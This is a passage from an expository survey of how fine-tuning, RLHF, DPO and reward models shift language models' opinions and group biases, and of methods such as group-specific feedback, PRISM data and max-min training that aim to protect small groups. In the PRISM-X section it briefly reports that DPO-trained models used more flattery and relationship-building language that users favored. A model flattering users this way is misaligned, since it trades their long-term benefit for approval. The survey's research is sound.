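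Leanings can also spread without any opinion data. Liu and colleagues had their partisan models answer ordinary test questions, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the leanings in every combination tested. But scores on three standard tests of social bias did not consistently follow the changes in opinion, so a developer who checks only for stereotypes could miss these changes. The study covers only large groups and represents each by its most common answer, so it measures only which side a model's answers favor.

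### Whose opinions the models moved toward

The best-known evidence on commercial models comes from Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who put 1,498 Pew questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs without naming any group in the prompt. They scored the similarity between a model's answers and a group's as 1 minus the normalized Wasserstein distance. OpenAI's base model davinci matched people with family incomes under $30,000 slightly better (0.801) than people with incomes of $100,000 or more (0.777). Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, matched the higher-income group better (0.708, against 0.692 for the lower-income group). Between davinci and text-davinci-003, similarity fell from 0.772 to 0.661 for very conservative people and from 0.774 to 0.721 for liberals.

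The later model matched all of these groups less well, and moved furthest from conservatives and people with low incomes. Much of the loss came from excessive certainty. The model typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on one answer, usually the most common one among liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent, which no large group of Americans did.

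AI21's model trained on human feedback stayed close to the company's base models, so the shift was not inevitable. Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups OpenAI's models moved toward resemble the raters described for InstructGPT, who were mostly young and college-educated and included almost nobody over 65. The raters for OpenAI's commercial models are not public, so the link is only suggestive. Rater pools also can't explain every poor match. All the models, including those trained without rater judgments, poorly matched the views of older people, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services.

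A newer paper, *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), compares three pairs of models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, each consisting of a base model and the model trained from it. The models answered 59 Pew questions about the economy in their own words, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's four options. The researchers did this for six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants, and also with no group named.

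The base models were closer to people in every case. Their average Wasserstein distance from human answers, on a scale from 0 to 3, was between 0.42 and 0.46, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for the post-trained versions and 0.58 for an even spread of answers. The base models also shrank the differences between groups to about 70 percent of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. Post-training therefore made answers more alike within each group and exaggerated the differences between groups.

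When the models were asked instead to state what percentage of a group would choose each answer, two of the three post-trained models did better than their base versions and the third tied. Post-training therefore seems to have widened the knowledge-to-simulation gap without erasing what the models knew about these groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model may answer as a helpful assistant playing a part, but they acknowledge that training may only have made its output less varied. Their comparison doesn't separate the effects of preference training from those of fine-tuning. Researchers outside the leading companies can't repeat it on the strongest commercial models, because those companies don't release the base versions.

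### Countries and dialects

In studies that can separate the stages, fine-tuning often accounts for more of the change than preference training. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) followed nine models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B through their training. In one test, the models read transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word without saying certain obvious clues, and had to guess the word. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English.

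The base models did badly on all three dialects, with accuracy of about 5 percent for Llama and 8 percent for Mistral. Fine-tuning one version of Mistral raised accuracy by 36.3 points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian and 20.3 for Indian, but the largest gap between dialects also grew, from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference training afterward changed much less.

The same study measured language models' agreement with public opinion in seven countries on 245 survey questions. Before post-training, Llama 2 agreed with Americans 0.3 points more than with Jordanians, and the chat version agreed with them 4.5 points more. The American lead over China rose from 1.4 to 3.1 points. All the models agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans before post-training, and more with Americans afterward. Agreement with Americans relative to Germans and Australians did not change significantly.

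Some side effects were beneficial. The fine-tuning data for Tülu 2, a chatbot built on Llama 2, was meant to be in English, but 13.1 percent of the examples were in other languages, and the chatbot's reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested. A modest share of examples can evidently have a large effect. Three of the study's four chatbots also learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4 instead of human raters, so "human feedback" describes their training only loosely.

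### Opinions in the reward model

A reward model can have preferences on topics outside its policy model's training prompts. Ryan and colleagues gave the Starling 7B reward model 554 questions from an internet forum, such as which country has the best flag, and filled in the name of each of 181 countries as the answer. On average, it scored 99.4 percent of the other countries below the United States. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans, its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the respondents' ranking. The language model trained with these rewards did not adopt the reward model's ranking and stayed close to its base model's. The researchers conclude that a reward model's preferences have little effect on topics that the training prompts don't raise.

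*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) audited seven open reward models, most of them released in 2023. For each OpinionQA question, Elle converted the rewards for the possible answers into a distribution and compared it with each group's answers. The reward models differed in how well they matched people overall but mostly agreed on which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They best matched Southerners and people with less formal education, almost the reverse of the pattern in OpenAI's chatbots. One possible reason is that small reward gaps produce nearly even distributions, which better match groups whose members are divided. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that every reward model leans toward educated liberals.

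Elle also tested whether a reward model would adjust if the prompt named a group, using three styles of prompt and 180 demographic groups defined by 12 traits. It reports "almost no statistically significant effects", although the overall tests detected a difference for each style (p < 0.001). The effect sizes were only 0.06 to 0.15, and the reward models usually ranked better on fit with a group when the prompt did not name it. Naming a group also made two of the reward models more likely to favor stereotyped sentences and one less likely.

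If a reward model gives nearly the same scores whichever group a persona prompt names, training on those scores does little to teach a language model to answer differently for different groups. However, Elle did not train language models on the rewards, and the Starling result shows that a reward model's bias does not always carry over to the chatbot trained with it. Later work tries to repair reward models with feedback from particular groups.

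### Transgender and non-binary people

Developers' usual bias tests could miss changes in how models describe transgender and non-binary people, because most cover only men and women. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 models for such changes. It compared four base models with three trained versions of each, which used fine-tuning alone, DPO alone, or fine-tuning followed by DPO. All the DPO versions used a β of 0.1 and the same English preference data.

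The researchers had the models continue 90,000 openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and a classifier judged whether each continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table gives the percentage of negative continuations for transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse identities minus the percentage for men and women.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuning | DPO | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
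| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

Fine-tuning followed by DPO, the usual sequence, widened the gap in three of the four models. DPO alone narrowed it in both Pythia models but more than doubled it in Llama 13B. Ovalle and colleagues also count Llama 7B as an improvement under DPO alone, but its change is well within the margin of error. DPO alone therefore usually did less harm than the full sequence, but it did not reliably narrow the gap.

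The researchers read a sample of continuations that had turned from neutral to negative and found more stories of rejection, hardship and sexual situations. Some of this may reflect real experience. A classifier of negative portrayals can't distinguish a prejudiced story about losing a job from a realistic one, so the numbers measure how negative the descriptions are, not whether members of these groups would recognize themselves in them.

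The preference data may be one cause. A search for terms such as "transgender" and "non binary" found 1,043 examples in a set drawn from Reddit, 250 in Anthropic's set on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 12 in OpenAssistant. Many of the Reddit examples are debates on contentious subjects. Some examples contain insults so that the model can learn to refuse them. Unlike DPO, fine-tuning on the same data never shows the model the rejected answers, and the researchers suspect that the model may copy the harmful content instead of learning to avoid it. They did not test this directly.

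They also calculated the reward implied by DPO, the logarithm of π(y) / π_ref(y), for 15,600 pairs of stigmatizing sentences that differ only in the group named. Seven of the eight DPO models gave the higher reward to the sentence about a transgender or non-binary person significantly more than half the time, and Llama 13B with fine-tuning before DPO did so for 91.5 percent of pairs. In the other three model families, fine-tuning before DPO lowered this share but made the continuations worse. This can happen because the implied reward measures only what DPO adds, not the bias already present in the fine-tuned reference model. An audit of rewards alone would therefore have rated the versions with worse continuations as safer in those three families.

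### Racial discrimination and dialect prejudice

The amount of preference training can matter as much as its content. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Ganguli, Askell and colleagues tested Anthropic models after different numbers of RLHF steps. They asked the models whether a law professor should admit a student to a popular class. The prompts used test scores and grades from real records and changed only whether the student was Black or white.

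They also told the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, to ignore race. After 50 steps of RLHF, it was still 15 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student. The difference disappeared at about 600 steps, and by 1,000 steps the model was 10 points more likely to recommend a Black student. Without that instruction, the bias against Black students shrank with more RLHF but never reached zero. Much of RLHF's effect was probably to make the model more ready to follow instructions about fairness, which it then took too far. More RLHF had no clear effect on a different test, which measured whether the model's choice of pronouns followed the share of women in each occupation.

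Prejudice is harder to shift when the prompt doesn't mention race. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) studied associations with African American English. They gave models a tweet in that dialect, or the same content in Standard American English, followed by "He is", and measured the probability of various adjectives. Because these prompts never state the speaker's race, they reveal covert associations. For comparison, the researchers also tested prompts that named the race.

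Before preference training, Llama 3 8B linked both the most flattering and the most unflattering adjectives to African American English, and neutral ones to Standard American English. DPO and two other preference methods left that pattern largely in place, while associations with explicitly named races changed more easily. Fine-tuning before DPO made the model more resistant to change. DPO strengthened the average adjective's association with African American English by about 19 percent when applied directly to the base model, but by only about 5 percent when the model was fine-tuned first. Nearly every model also linked less prestigious jobs to African American English when the tweets in the two dialects differed in content.

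These experiments trained only LoRA adapters, so heavier training might achieve more. Llama 3 Instruct, which went through far more post-training, had a flatter pattern, but it associated nearly all the adjectives, good and bad, with Standard American English. Barnhart and colleagues also trained on 74,806 preference examples that GPT-3.5 had translated into African American English. When the tweets matched in content, training on the translated examples shifted the adjectives no further than training on the originals had. The translated examples kept the original raters' judgments about which answer was better.

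## Training on feedback from particular groups

A direct test of the raters' influence keeps the training method the same and changes who gives the feedback.

### One model per group

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, ran this experiment with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person read five chatbot replies to prompts about gender and rated each one for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The replies came from a model without safety filters. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy, so its replies varied widely and some were abusive.

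About three people rated each of the 1,761 replies, and they gave different scores in 85 percent of cases. Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18 percent lower for men than for women. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27 percent greater for conservatives than for liberals, and 44 percent greater for Black participants than for White ones. But people within each group also disagreed. No group scored above 0.44 for toxicity on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when raters always agree.

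The researchers then trained separate models with DPO on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, training only LoRA adapters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent.

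| Groups compared | Quality the raters judged | Difference between the models | Difference on the other quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | 0.049 (p = 0.010) | Not significant (p = 0.50) |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | 0.046 (p = 0.001) | Not significant (p = 0.88) |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 (p = 0.002) | Not significant (p = 0.86) |

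A difference of 0.049 means that GPT-4o-mini labeled about five more answers per hundred as emotionally aware. In all three comparisons, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Women rated more replies as toxic, and the model trained on their ratings was less toxic. Liberal and White participants were less likely to rate a reply as emotionally aware, and the models trained on their ratings showed more emotional awareness.

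In another experiment by Ali and colleagues, training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, and training on emotional awareness lowered toxicity by about 0.15. Their conclusion that training encodes a group's values without unintended changes in the other quality is therefore too strong. The nonsignificant results show only that they detected no difference between groups in how much training on one quality changed the other. Training on a group's ratings also changed accuracy on a general knowledge test, by up to 4.5 points in one model, though in no consistent direction.

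### Whose standard the grader applied

The experiment shows that training on a group's feedback measurably changes a model. The raters never judged the trained models, so the experiment doesn't show that members of the group would find the model more faithful to them.

GPT-4o-mini judged every answer by the same standard of emotional awareness, but Black participants had seen emotional awareness in more of the original replies than White participants had. The model trained on Black participants' feedback may have learned to write in ways that Black readers find emotionally aware and GPT-4o-mini does not, or it may have learned less. The scores would look the same in both cases. The first explanation is plausible because Occhipinti and colleagues found that language models given no demographic profile usually gave ratings closest to those of White and college-educated annotators.

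To check GPT-4o-mini's grading, two experts rated 50 of the answers, and their agreement with it averaged 85 percent. Random errors at that rate would tend to hide a difference between two models rather than create one. A false difference could still appear if GPT-4o-mini systematically gave better ratings to the style that one group's feedback encourages, and 50 answers are too few to rule out a bias of five points.

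The study also had little data on small groups. Its 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Eighteen participants used they/them pronouns (about 90 ratings), and six were American Indian or Alaska Native (about 30 ratings). The researchers trained no models for these groups.

### Keeping or discarding disagreement

When people rate the same reply differently, developers have to decide how to handle the disagreement. Ali and colleagues compared five ways to do this, using all participants' toxicity ratings.

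| Method | Ratings or labels left | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues infer that disagreement between raters is useful information, but the methods also differ greatly in how much training data they keep. Requiring unanimity discards about 85 percent of the replies, which could explain much of its poor result.

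Comparing averaging with majority voting avoids this problem, because both leave one label per reply. If three people rate a reply's toxicity as 2, 2 and 5, the majority vote is 2, which ignores the third rating, while the average is 3. Averaging worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from letting dissenting ratings affect the label at all.

Averaging ratings gives a small group only limited influence. One dissenter among three raters changes the average noticeably, but one among a hundred hardly does, much as in the pooled reward of ordinary RLHF. An average also gives the same label to a reply that everyone rates 3 and one that splits raters evenly between 1 and 5. The experiment measured toxicity, so it doesn't show whether dissenters saw more of their own views in the model.

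These technical choices mattered more than who the raters were. Switching from majority voting to keeping every rating changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the difference between female and male raters. Reducing the five-point ratings to two categories weakened the effect from −0.242 to −0.198. When the researchers trained on both qualities together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization reduced it by 0.020.

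### PRISM and Community Alignment

Training on a group's feedback requires a dataset that records who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes one built with 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first described themselves and how they wanted AI to behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, on subjects of their choice, and rated the replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The team encouraged them to discuss their values and controversial subjects in some of the conversations. Each rating links to a profile without a name, so researchers can select the ratings of any group in the sample.

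Kirk and colleagues used the data to simulate letting different groups of people choose a model. They drew a set of raters, found the model those raters liked best, and calculated how well it would suit everyone else. In the US sample, the population fared worse when 100 men chose than when 100 representative people did. When 100 White people chose, the average for the whole population appeared to improve, but people who were not White were worse off. No model suited everyone, and even the most popular one came first in only 45 percent of its comparisons with up to three others. The simulation chose among existing models, so it doesn't show how much training on each group's ratings would change a model.

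PRISM has large gaps in the people and languages it covers. Its participants all came from Prolific and spoke English, and 99 percent of the text is in English. Only the British and American samples were designed to match the census, and the dataset as a whole skews toward White, Western and educated people.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which covers fewer countries but contains much more data from each person. Its annotators live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

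| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| People in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 473 | 2,215 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

A group that made up 1 percent of the annotators would supply about 270 comparisons in PRISM and 2,300 in the newer Community Alignment dataset. But Community Alignment includes no African or Middle Eastern country, and its balanced samples have no targets for religion or disability.

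Recruiting the right annotators isn't enough if the answers they can choose from are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism* gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, annotators can't express a preference for one that draws on faith.

In the same study, nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people chose among replies that reflected different values, and 21 models answered the same prompts. The models' English answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. These answers favored secular values over traditional ones, and self-expression over economic and physical security. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, a set of four answers contained none that reflected traditional values or none that reflected security.

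As a remedy, the researchers asked one model for four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They tested this by training models to favor each kind of value. With PRISM's original answers, the fine-tuned models beat their untrained versions little more often than chance. With the more varied answers, they won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers and judged the results, so no religious or traditional users confirmed that the models suited them better. The experiment does show that the choice of answers can prevent a model from learning a preference. If no answer reflects a small group's views, raters can't teach those views to a model, even if they all belong to that group.

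### Asking the raters to judge the result

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the human test that Ali and colleagues did not, but for individuals instead of groups. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned to compare four versions of Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which. One was the standard model, another had a prompt describing the participant, and a third had DPO training on the combined feedback of all PRISM participants. The fourth had this training too, but also learned a short code for each person, which it received before every prompt to adapt it to that person's past ratings.

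After seeing one reply from each model, participants chose the personalized model 31.8 percent of the time, the model trained on pooled feedback 28.5 percent, the standard model 22.0 percent and the prompted model 17.7 percent. After full conversations, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the standard model on a 100-point scale, and the personalized model 1.5 points above the pooled model. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on feedback from a diverse pool rather than from the person's own feedback.

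Some of the pooled model's advantage also came from length. The trained models wrote longer replies, which people tended to choose, and the advantage shrank sharply once the researchers adjusted for this. The trained models also used more flattery and more language meant to build a relationship with the user. Participants favored both, though they may not benefit from them in the long run.

Feedback pooled within a group would fall between these two cases, with more data than one person supplies but less consistent preferences. The experiment did not include a model trained on pooled group feedback, so it can't show whether group members would prefer one.

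The researchers also tested an AI grader by having GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's profile, and rank the same four conversations. Its overall ranking nearly matched the participants', except that it placed the pooled model above the personalized one, which participants had slightly preferred. It picked the person's own favorite 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings had the same favorite 69 percent of the time. An AI grader may thus detect large differences between models but misjudge small ones, and the group differences that GPT-4o-mini found were small.

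### Repairing reward models

A developer who can't recruit new raters can try to correct the reward model. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, first measured how often nine reward models agreed with PRISM participants about which of two replies was better. Agreement differed significantly by ethnicity in all nine, with gaps of 3.5 to 8.4 percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. The gaps were 0.8 to 5.6 points for gender and 7.8 to 16.1 for religion. The religion gaps are probably inflated, because religion divides participants into more and smaller groups, which widens the gap between the highest and lowest by chance.

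They also had language models answer controversial questions as members of various groups, then scored the answers. Answers written as non-binary people earned an average reward of −6.02, compared with −5.57 for men and −5.47 for women. Among six ethnic categories, answers written as Indigenous people scored lowest. The scoring may penalize these groups' views or the way a language model imitates them.

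Their repair method, Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM), uses pairs of these imitated answers to which the reward model gives very different scores. It adjusts the model to minimize

(1 − λ) × (r₁ − r₂)² + λ × (change in the weights)².

The first term pulls the two rewards together, the second keeps the reward model close to its original state, and λ controls the balance between them. If λ were 0, the reward model could satisfy the formula by giving every answer the same score, which would make the rewards equal but useless.

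FaRM reduced the average gap in agreement across the nine demographic traits from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one reward model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in another. Agreement rose for groups that the models had matched poorly, and sometimes fell slightly for those they had matched well. FaRM also lowered scores by 3 to 11 points on each of four standard tests of reward models, which cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Li and colleagues picked the best value of λ using the test data, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

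When a repair such as FaRM succeeds, the reward model scores two groups' answers equally, so training on those scores does not change the language model's odds of giving one group's answer over the other's. FaRM could therefore stop preference training from pushing out a group's views, but it would not teach the model what the group prefers or restore views that the model already seldom expresses.

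*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) applies fairness constraints during the reward model's original training instead of afterward. The constraints require the model to rank answers equally well for every group, or for people who are alike in other relevant ways. Each example needs a group label, which can come from the annotators or be predicted by a classifier. Predicted labels are likely to be least reliable for the groups with the fewest examples.

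Reward models often score groups unevenly. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found significant differences between groups' average rewards in all eight leading models it tested, although the two best performers had smaller gaps. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that a more recent model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person.

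That bias may affect training less than it appears to, because training compares answers to the same prompt, and a bonus that applies equally to all of them cancels out. The same study found that the reward model also gives higher scores to answers tailored to the person in the prompt. This preference does not cancel out, so it trains the language model to treat people differently. That is harmful if two patients need the same advice, but a model has to treat people differently to some extent to answer as different groups would.

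### Participation and consent

None of these methods fully answers the objection that a group is represented only if its members take part and consent. Kirk and colleagues partly share this concern, and their PRISM paper describes participation as a form of justice. People whose writing ends up in pretraining data contribute without being asked, while raters at least play an active part. But Kirk and colleagues concede that this participation "remains thin", because raters usually receive no share of the profits and have no guarantee that anyone will act on their views.

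The projects differ in how much they let people decide. Ali and colleagues told participants that their ratings would help train future models, but the researchers chose the subject and defined the qualities to rate. PRISM participants chose their own subjects and could explain in their own words what they wanted. They also agreed to the public release of their ratings, which lets developers they have never heard of train on them. FaRM does not require participation by the groups it is meant to help, so a developer could use it to equalize the scores of "Indigenous perspectives" without consulting any Indigenous people.

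One reply is that group consent is hard to define. A person can consent to the use of their own ratings, but the 18 people in Ali and colleagues' study who used they/them pronouns can't consent for everyone who does. Organizations that claim to speak for a group may not reflect its members' wishes, as the dispute between autistic people and their relatives shows. Another reply is that models already describe these groups, largely from text by outsiders, and would go on doing so while developers waited for consent.

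Some evidence suggests that people prefer being asked for their preferences to having them inferred. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated how acceptable they found six ways of adapting a model to them. Methods that ask people directly, such as having them rate answers or state their preferences, averaged 74 out of 100. Methods that infer preferences from other information, such as chat history or psychological traits, averaged 52. The sample was not designed to represent small groups, so their members may feel differently.

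These replies support asking more people, but they don't address the objection of a group that wants no model to speak for it. Individual ratings are also a poor way to reach a collective decision, and Kirk and colleagues note that people who deliberate together may reach different conclusions from people asked one at a time. Consent is easier to establish for groups that govern themselves, such as some Indigenous nations and churches, because they have bodies that can discuss a project, set conditions for it or refuse it.

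## Changing the training objective to protect small groups

Ordinary preference training pools all the raters' choices, so it works much like a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that with unlimited data, a single Bradley-Terry reward ranks answers as the Borda count ranks candidates, by how often a randomly chosen person would prefer each one to a randomly chosen alternative. This favors answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. Several research teams have built training methods around other rules, which give small groups more protection.

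### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward model with one for each group of raters. It identifies the groups from the raters' choices, without using demographic data. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The method assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their past choices, then trains each model on the choices of its own raters. It repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Members of a group share preferences but not necessarily an identity, so a small community whose members disagree could be split across several groups.

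At each step, the algorithm calculates every group's average reward from the language model's current answers, then updates the model to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average, with the usual KL penalty. Once another group has the lowest average, training switches to that group.

In the earlier two-group example, pooled training almost eliminated the minority's answer. Fitted separately, the majority's preference for answer 1 (80 percent of choices) gives a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The minority's preference for answer 2 (90 percent) gives a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Suppose that each group's less-liked answer has a reward of zero, and ignore the KL penalty. If the model gives answer 1 with probability p, the majority's average reward is 1.39p and the minority's is 2.20(1 − p). The lower of the two is as high as possible when they are equal, which happens at

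p = 2.20 / (1.39 + 2.20) = 0.61.

The model therefore gives answer 1 about 61 percent of the time and the minority's answer about 39 percent. This calculation does not depend on the size of the groups, so a minority of 1 percent would get the same result as one of 10 percent.

Under this rule, a group with a stronger preference can get its favorite answer less often. If the minority chose answer 2 in 99 percent of cases, its reward gap would be 4.60, and the model would give answer 2 only 23 percent of the time, because that smaller share would be enough to bring the minority's average reward level with the majority's. The compromise also matches neither group's split between the answers, so max-min training does not optimize for subgroup fidelity.

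### The impossibility result and the experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a model trained on a single reward must fall short for a group with distinctive preferences. The example shows why. The two groups' rates of choosing answer 1 differ by 0.7, and the majority supplies 0.9 of the raters, so the pooled rate misses the minority's by 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. For the general case, Chakraborty and colleagues assume unlimited data and rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features. They compare the single-reward model with the best model for the group alone, and state that the group's loss is at least

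constant × ε(1 − η) / β²,

where η is the group's share of the raters, ε measures how far its preferences stand out from those of other groups, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The printed proof supports only a weaker version, with ε(1 − η) squared, but either version gives a loss above zero for any distinctive group.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. When a group shrinks from 10 percent of raters to 1 percent, 1 − η rises only from 0.90 to 0.99, so the formula does not predict that very small groups do much worse than fairly small ones. A max-min model can't match a model built for one group either, because it still has to work for every group.

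The experiments use artificial groups. In a small test with GPT-2, 80 percent of simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20 percent preferred short ones, two preferences that are easy to satisfy together. Training with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

A larger test used groups with opposing preferences. GPT-4 simulated raters instructed to prefer, for example, answers that a schoolchild could understand or answers that only a specialist could. The researchers trained Tulu2-7B on the ratings, and GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers to 50 prompts with the original model's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won by each group's standard, with group A first. In the last column, group A is the majority.

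| Preferences of groups A and B | Max-min | Single reward, even mix | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / specialist | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / detailed | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Max-min training raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points and the majority's by 0.5 to 2.4 compared with training on the single reward from the 10-to-1 mix. The majority's win rate was lower than with some models trained on 2-to-1 or 6-to-1 mixes, but by no more than about a point.

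These figures probably overstate the benefit. The researchers describe training their separate reward models on equal numbers of each kind of rater, so the even mix is the fairer baseline, and group B gained between 2 and 8 points over it. With 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

### Rewards have no common zero

The 61 percent in the example depends on an assumption about where zero lies on each group's reward scale, which preference data cannot check. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding the same number to all of one group's rewards leaves the predicted choices unchanged but can change which group appears worst off. The table shows how the result changes with the choice of zero.

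| Outcome given a reward of zero in each group | How often the model gives answer 1 |
|---|---|
| The less-liked answer | 61% |
| An even mix of the two answers | 50% |
| The favorite answer | 39% |

Each choice of zero point reflects a different idea of fairness. If the less-liked answer is set to zero, rewards measure how far each group is above its worst outcome. If the favorite is set to zero, they measure how much each group gives up. An even mix is a natural zero if the reference model gives the answers equal probability, because rewards then measure what each group has gained from training. More arbitrary choices can remove the protection. If the minority's rewards in the first row were all 1.39 higher, the minority would never appear worse off than the majority, and the model would always give answer 1.

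The KL penalty does not solve this problem, because it is the same for every group. In the first row, with an even reference model, a β of 0.1 or 1 still gives 61 percent. The MaxMin-RLHF algorithm compares the learned rewards directly, without first putting them on a common scale. Its choice of the worst-off group may therefore depend partly on accidents of how each reward model was initialized and trained.

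### Comparing prediction errors instead

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) train the language model to minimize the highest DPO loss of any group. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the choices that a group's raters made. It depends only on differences between rewards, so it can be compared across groups even though rewards have no fixed zero.

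Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After drawing a training example, it increases the weight of that example's group according to the loss, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It updates the language model in proportion to the group's new weight, so groups with persistently high losses have more influence. It also corrects for the amount of data from each group, so a group doesn't lose influence merely because it has fewer examples.

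The prompt also names the group, so the model can learn different answers for different groups. In the two-group example, it could learn both the majority's 80/20 split and the minority's 10/90 split. If the prompt did not name the group, the model would minimize the highest group loss by predicting an even split, because moving toward either group would raise the other's loss. Training would then leave the reference model unchanged, as with a balanced pool of raters.

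Comparing losses assumes that groups with equal losses are equally well served. Even a perfect prediction leaves some loss when a group's members disagree. In the example, that unavoidable loss is 0.50 for the majority and 0.33 for the more united minority. The algorithm would therefore keep increasing the majority's weight even after the model had learned both groups' preferences perfectly.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on a small model, Gemma-2B, using real survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They used a variant with a squared loss, which is less likely than DPO to push probabilities to extremes. For each question, they treated a country's most common answer as preferred and a random other answer as rejected. This teaches the model each country's most common opinion but not how opinion is divided within the country.

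Across five runs, training with group weights gave the worst-served country a lower loss and higher accuracy than the same training without them, and it narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. The two worst-served countries were the second and fifth groups, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the paper's list of countries. Japan had the most data of the five countries, so a method that protected only groups with little data could have missed it.

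Ramesh and colleagues present these results in charts and do not quantify any decline in performance for the other three countries. They accept that protecting the worst-served group can lower average performance. They suggest minimizing a weighted combination of the average loss and the highest group loss, but leave the choice of weights to later work. They also expect their method to help little when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. In simulations where two groups differed only in size, giving more weight to the smaller group's examples worked nearly as well as their method.

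### Groups with few examples

Max-min training needs an accurate reward for each group, which is hard to learn from a handful of ratings. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF brought the two groups near parity only once the minority reached about 20 percent. Many under-examined groups make up 1 percent of the population or less.

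SharedRep-RLHF relies on the fact that groups often have some preferences in common. A shared layer of the reward model, trained on all the raters' choices, reduces each answer to a small number of traits. Each group has its own weights for those traits. If everyone values correct answers, the model can learn to recognize correctness from the majority's ratings, and it needs the minority's ratings only to learn how much that group values it.

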